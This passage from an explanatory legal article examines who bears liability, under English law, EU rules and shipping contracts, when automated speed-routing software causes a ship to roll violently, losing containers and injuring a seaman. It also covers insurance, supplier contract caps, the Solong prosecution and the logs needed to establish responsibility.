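A separate treaty limits the owner's total liability for one incident according to the ship's tonnage. The current limit on property claims for a ship of 140,000 gross tonnage is about 58 million SDR, or $80 million, with a separate and higher limit for death and injury. The loss of 100 containers would fall far below the property limit, but the limit would matter if the ship sank with all its cargo.

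An owner loses this overall limit only if claimants prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly knowing that such a loss would probably happen. Failing to test the program wouldn't be enough. Claimants would have a better case if senior managers knew that the program had caused violent rolling on three sister ships and left it running to save fuel, but they would still have to prove that the managers knew a loss was probable.

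Liability insurance, which shipowners buy from mutual insurers called P&I clubs, would normally cover the cargo and injury claims. The clubs have told Teare that they now routinely see allegations of poor voyage planning in cargo claims. He doubted that *Libra* would hurt shipowners as much as some feared, because cargo owners must still prove that the plan's defect was serious enough. TT Club's *Legal eagle*, written from an insurer's point of view, says the decision has already considerably affected cargo claims.

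Damage to the ship falls under its hull insurance. Under English law, a hull insurer can usually refuse to pay if the owner knowingly sent the ship to sea unseaworthy and this caused the loss. The insurer could therefore refuse a claim if the technical department had warned the owner by e-mail that the program ignored rolling. Many marine policies also exclude losses caused by the malicious use of computers, so an owner might have cover for a programming mistake but not for a false route sent by a hacker.

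### Owner against charterer

Many time charters divide cargo claims under the Inter-Club Agreement, a formula drawn up by the P&I clubs. The owner bears the whole claim if it resulted from unseaworthiness or an error in navigation. The owner and charterer usually share other claims equally, unless there is clear evidence that one of them caused the loss.

The shipowner in the example would therefore probably bear the whole cargo claim, whether a court blamed the program or the officer. The slower speed saved the charterer money on fuel, but the formula does not include this saving.

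The agreement doesn't cover damage to the ship. The owner could argue that the charterer must compensate it for that damage because it resulted from obeying the charterer's orders. Since *The Hill Harmony*, an order about the ocean route can count as a commercial order of this kind. But the compensation doesn't cover ordinary navigational risks that the owner agreed to take. The charterer also ordered only the use of the program, and the missing limit was in software the owner had chosen.

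The owner would have a stronger claim if the charterer's own routing company had sent the new speed and the charterer had ordered the ship to follow it. Even then, the charterer would ask why the captain hadn't refused an unsafe order. A charter could settle this by stating who must set and check the program's safety limits, and who pays if they are wrong.

### Owner against the software supplier

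The supplier will rely on its contract. Business software contracts often cap damages at the fees paid over a set period and exclude lost profits. A routing supplier may add that its output is only advice and the captain remains responsible. Avikus takes a similar position by calling its control system "Level 2". If the supplier charged $3,000 a year, the figure in IMO's older guidance, and capped its liability at one year's fees, the owner would recover less than a thousandth of the cargo claim.

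English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms. But this protection generally doesn't apply when the contract has no connection with the UK except the parties' choice of English law, which is common in shipping. An owner should therefore negotiate the cap before buying, especially if the software controls the engine. The supplier's description of the output as "advice" is also less convincing when the program changes the ship's speed by itself.

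The cargo owners aren't parties to that contract, so they might try to sue the supplier for negligence. An English court would probably be reluctant to allow it. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a similar claim over the *Nicholas H*, which sank after a classification society's surveyor let it continue with temporary repairs. The cargo owners had recovered only part of their loss from the shipowner and wanted the rest from the society. The Lords thought holding the society liable would upset the division of risk in the cargo rules. A software supplier could make the same argument, although it sells its product for profit and may control the ship more directly than a surveyor does.

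### The injured seaman and the new EU directive

The seaman would first claim against his employer, usually the shipowner or a manager acting for the owner. Seafarers' contracts often provide fixed payments for injury without proof of fault, and he may be able to claim more if the employer was negligent.

A new EU product liability directive may also let him claim from the supplier. The European Parliament says it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. But the final text from the Council of the European Union treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification was a software update. So if an update in 2027 gave an advisory program control of the engine, the new directive could apply to a program sold in 2025.

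The directive covers software explicitly, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. But few of the people who lost money in the example could use it:

| Who suffered the loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The injured seaman | Yes |
| A family whose household goods were in a lost container | Yes |
| A company whose goods were in a lost container | No, because only natural persons can claim |
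| The shipowner, for damage to the ship | No, for the same reason |

An insurer that compensated the seaman could take over his claim against the supplier. The directive could therefore help a P&I club recover an injury payment, even though it gives the shipowner no claim for loss of or damage to the ship.

The seaman would have to prove that the program was defective and caused his injury, but a court must presume a defect if the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect is likely. The supplier can't use a contract to limit its liability to him, and it remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce.

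The officer's failure to override the program wouldn't reduce the supplier's liability to the seaman, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's mistake. An officer hurt in the same accident might receive less if his own carelessness contributed to it. The supplier would also struggle to argue that the program was safe if someone watched it closely. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes the behaviour of a machine operator who loses concentration, and a warning can't make a defective product safe.

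The seaman may still have no claim if EU law doesn't apply. A court would first have to decide which country's law governs the injury, and a Filipino injured in the Pacific on a Korean ship with Korean software has no obvious connection with the EU. If EU law does apply and a foreign manufacturer sold the product in the EU, the directive also allows claims against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative there.

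### The AI Act, autonomous-ship contracts and IMO

The EU AI Act regulates the safety of AI systems and leaves compensation to other law. Under the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to equipment covered by the EU's marine equipment directive. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 105* requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight, into account when it sets technical and testing standards for AI safety components in that equipment.

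The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also state that AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A speed optimiser that can cause a ship to roll violently seems to fall within this exception, even if its supplier describes it as a fuel-saving tool. A program that runs in an office ashore may not be marine equipment, in which case these standards wouldn't cover it.

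Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2028 as the new starting date for the rules on high-risk AI built into regulated products, but that date applies to a list of products that doesn't include marine equipment. Member states may now allow real-world tests of AI in marine equipment under an agreed plan, so a European trial of automatic routing could take place before specific standards exist.

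Contracts for autonomous ships are also at an early stage. In December 2024, BIMCO released AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard agreement for companies that manage remotely controlled or autonomous ships for their owners (BIMCO, 2024). The manager must maintain the equipment needed for remote or autonomous operation, and the contract covers insurance for the remote operations centre (ROC). The law firm Haynes Boone points out that the contract requires "sound ROC management practice" without defining it. Until the industry develops common practices, the parties may disagree about whether a centre should have noticed a bad route.

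AUTOSHIPMAN wouldn't normally apply to the ship in the example, which has a full crew and no control centre. The shipowner needs similar terms in the software licence, covering who maintains the program, monitors it and insures against its mistakes.

IMO's Legal Committee hasn't produced liability rules for autonomous ships. LISCR (2026), which runs the Liberian ship registry, reports that in April 2026 the committee adopted a revised road map but declined to set up a working group for its next session, because it considered one premature until the MASS Code had progressed. IMO adopted the Code a month later, which largely removed that reason, but the existing cargo and limitation treaties will still apply for years.

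### What the flag State does

The flag State wouldn't normally pay for any of the losses. It would receive the captain's report of the lost containers, investigate the accident, and decide whether to act against the company or an officer whose certificate it had issued. It should also find out who approved the automatic control and whether anyone had assessed its effect on rolling. A flag State that treats speed optimisers as ordinary equipment may never have examined either question.

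Lost containers can also pollute the sea. Friedman points out that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines pollution as something people cause, so it may not cover pollution caused by an autonomous ship. That argument shouldn't help the owner in the example, because people chose the program, approved the plan and were on the bridge.

### How prosecutors pursue a captain

The *Solong* case shows how closely a criminal court examines a captain's conduct, although no routing program was to blame. The container ship hit an anchored tanker in 2025, killing one of its own crew, Mark Angelo Pernia. In February 2026 a London jury convicted the captain, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*).

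Motin said he had seen the tanker, tried to switch to manual steering and failed. He claimed that the stickers beside the steering buttons, which showed a robot's head for autopilot and a ship's wheel for manual, had confused him. In a separate ruling, Baker rejected this account. He relied on evidence that another captain had explained the stickers to Motin, who had then sailed with them for months, and on what Motin had told his chief engineer after the collision. Baker concluded that Motin had probably failed to keep a lookout and hadn't noticed the tanker until the ships collided or just before.

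Motin had also routinely sailed without the bridge watch alarm, which checks that an officer is alert. Baker did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision, but he gave Motin less credit for his good record because of this practice.

A court would probably ask similar questions if the seaman in the rolling accident had died. A captain who had approved a tested program, left clear orders and gone to bed would have a good defense against a charge of gross negligence, while one who had switched off the rolling alarm and ignored two earlier incidents would be at much greater risk of conviction. Countries differ in what they treat as a crime, and some prosecute seafarers for pollution or for endangering a ship even when nobody dies.

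They also differ in how fairly they treat the accused. Marine Link's *Solong Captain's Sentencing Highlights Rights Denied to Other Seafarers* (2026) contrasts Motin's trial with the case of Ali Albokhari, who is serving 30 years in a Turkish prison. IMO's Legal Committee adopted guidelines on the fair treatment of detained seafarers in March 2025, but a year later, according to LISCR, delegates were still worried about arbitrary detention and long proceedings.

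### Does the captain take the blame for other people's decisions?

Critics of automation worry, with good reason, that captains will take the blame for decisions made by software companies and offices ashore. In IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), governments agreed that a captain can delegate some tasks but not overriding responsibility. When the ship enters port, the captain is also easier to reach than a programmer who may be on another continent. Suppliers describe the captain as responsible, and a carrier can defeat a cargo claim by proving that its officer navigated badly.

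The worry is much less justified when it comes to money. In *Libra*, the carrier paid for its officers' planning mistakes despite arguing that it had given them everything they needed. A captain is also unlikely to have $5 million, so cargo owners have little reason to pursue one. The new EU directive lets injured people claim from the software supplier even if an officer could have prevented the accident.

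Insurance can't protect a captain from a criminal conviction or repair a damaged career. Captains are most likely to be blamed unfairly when they have approved something they couldn't realistically check. In the example, the captain approved a plan that showed a wave limit of 7 metres but didn't show that the program ignored wave timing. Blaming the captain for that gap would be unfair, but the owner and the supplier could both have found it. If the screen had displayed "Roll risk not checked" and the captain had approved the plan anyway, the captain would deserve a larger share of the blame.

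### What the logs would have to record

A log that says "Plan approved by master, 14:05" would be worse than useless to this captain. It would make the captain look responsible for the change on the sixth night, which nobody on board approved. To show who decided what, the records would have to answer more specific questions:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Was the program defective when the ship sailed? | Software version, safety limits, and the ship's draught and stability data |
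| Who or what started the change? | The source of each command, with the user's name if a person sent it |
| Did anyone approve it? | The name, the time, and exactly which changes the approval covered |
| What could that person have known? | The screen as it appeared, including the forecast's age and any warnings |
| Could the officer have stopped it? | Alarms, the control mode, attempts to override and the ship's response |
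| Did the owner or supplier know of the problem? | Earlier fault reports, test results and updates |

The records should also identify who set each safety limit. If, a month before the accident, the owner's office raised the wave limit from 5 to 7 metres, the captain's approval of the plan is weaker evidence of the captain's responsibility than it appears.

The supplier should keep a working copy of each software version. Experts could then rerun the program with the same forecast, add a rolling limit, and see whether it still slowed the ship to 12 knots. If it set the speed at 16 knots instead, that would be strong evidence that the missing limit caused the loss. Teare expects software engineers to become important expert witnesses and called the prospect "depressing", but they could answer this question better than a former captain.

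Records of the controls matter as much as records of the route. In the *Solong* case, the judge had to decide whether it was plausible that Motin had pressed the wrong steering button. A reliable record of every button press would have shown whether he did. The clocks on the bridge equipment, engine controls and routing program also need to agree. If one is two minutes slow, an officer's override could appear to come after the rolling began when it came before.

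The time limits for claims are much longer than the Code's 30 days. Cargo owners normally have a year to sue under the Hague-Visby Rules. Under the EU directive, an injured person has three years from learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, but generally no later than ten years after the product went on the market. Companies should save the full record as soon as anyone reports an injury, lost cargo or unusually heavy rolling, but they don't need to keep every screen from every voyage for ten years.

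Access to the records is important too, since the supplier may hold them and may also be a defendant. The contract should give the owner a complete, readable copy. The directive gives suppliers another reason to keep good logs, because under it a court should presume that a product was defective if the law requires the product to record its operation and it can't.
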